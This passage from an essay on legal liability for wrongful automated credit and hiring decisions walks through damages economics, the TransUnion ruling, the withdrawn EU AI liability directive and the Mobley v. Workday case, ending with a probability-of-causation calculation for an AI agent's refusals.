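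That works because customers can see a false charge on their statements and dispute it. A wrongful refusal is much harder to recognize. Suppose that false matches cause lender B to refuse 50 people a year, and each loses $1,200 by staying on expensive card debt. A better identity check would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 40 of these refusals, saving applicants $48,000. If lender B had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would buy the check. If only one victim in 20 could prove the mistake, the check would reduce the lender's expected payments by only $2,400, so the lender would not buy it.

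The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed a remedy in 1998:

damages = harm / probability of having to pay

Each successful applicant would then receive $1,200 / 0.05 = $24,000, and the lender would again have a reason to buy the check. But a court could set that figure only if it knew how many people the lender had wrongly refused, including those who never found out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also limits punitive damages to $10,000 in an individual's lawsuit.

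US law does not make lenders pay for most mistakes of this kind. Lenders have no general duty to make correct loan decisions. If lender B refused someone because of a stranger's debt, did not discriminate, and accurately named the debt in its notice, it might owe nothing. A notice that left out the fundraising page could be unlawful if the page was a principal reason for the refusal, but the applicant would first have to find out that it was.

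Even a proven error may not lead to compensation. In the *TransUnion* case, 8,185 people had misleading terrorist-list alerts in their credit files. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered the kind of harm needed to sue for damages over the alerts.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to address the difficulty of proving liability. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. This kind of liability would have depended on records, so it could not have replaced them. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

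### Mobley v. Workday

A US hiring lawsuit shows how hard it can be to prove an error when several companies share a decision. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes human resources software, in 2023 after employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him before employers had considered him. Unlike the *Eightfold* case, which concerns whether a vendor must treat its scores as consumer reports, Mobley's case concerns whether a vendor is liable for discrimination when its customers do the hiring.

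In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. If employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's software, Workday could be liable for rejecting them unlawfully. On May 16, 2025, she preliminarily allowed people with age discrimination claims to pursue them collectively. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss further claims. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) treats that ruling as a warning to employers. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that claims under California law survived because Workday has its headquarters there.

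These rulings let the case continue but did not find that Workday discriminated. On November 10, 2026, the company asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its two filings. Workday says it only supplied software and "made none of the decisions" in dispute. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

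To belong to the age discrimination group, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. More than 15,000 people have joined, and Workday argues that there is no evidence its features did this to the overwhelming majority of them. Applicants cannot see which features an employer switched on or what score they received. If Workday's argument succeeds, the missing records will have protected it. An applicant to lender A would not have this problem, because the lender could be asked to produce the scorecard and the six entries.

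Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway. Suppose 10,000 people apply and a biased tool raises the failure rate from 95% to 97%. The tool causes 200 of the 9,700 failures, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 2%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so no individual could win on these figures alone, even though the tool harmed 200 people.

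According to Workday, the applicants' expert also did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. An outcome test could have shown a pattern across the group, but it requires data on which group each applicant belongs to. The plaintiffs may have answers to all of these points, and the court has not yet ruled on them.

Saved evidence can make an individual claim much easier to prove. In the replay example, the refusal rate was 0.85 with the judgment and 0.30 without it. If the judgment never made a refusal less likely, the chance that it caused this refusal was (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.85, or about 65%. With only 20 runs of each version, the true figure could be well below half. About 130 runs of each with the same refusal rates would narrow the range to roughly 53% to 76%. A court could still use the result as evidence, although the test would miss any effect the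 judgment had on the agent's later searches.

The supplier might hold that evidence, and the logs that Article 12 of the AI Act will require may not include the pages the agent read. In US lending, the applicant may have an easier way to sue the supplier than Mobley had. Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions, which could cover a company whose agent recommends refusals. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by making lender B responsible for the agent's errors as if they were its own and letting it recover the cost from the supplier. The applicant would then need to prove that the decision was wrong, but not which company caused the mistake.
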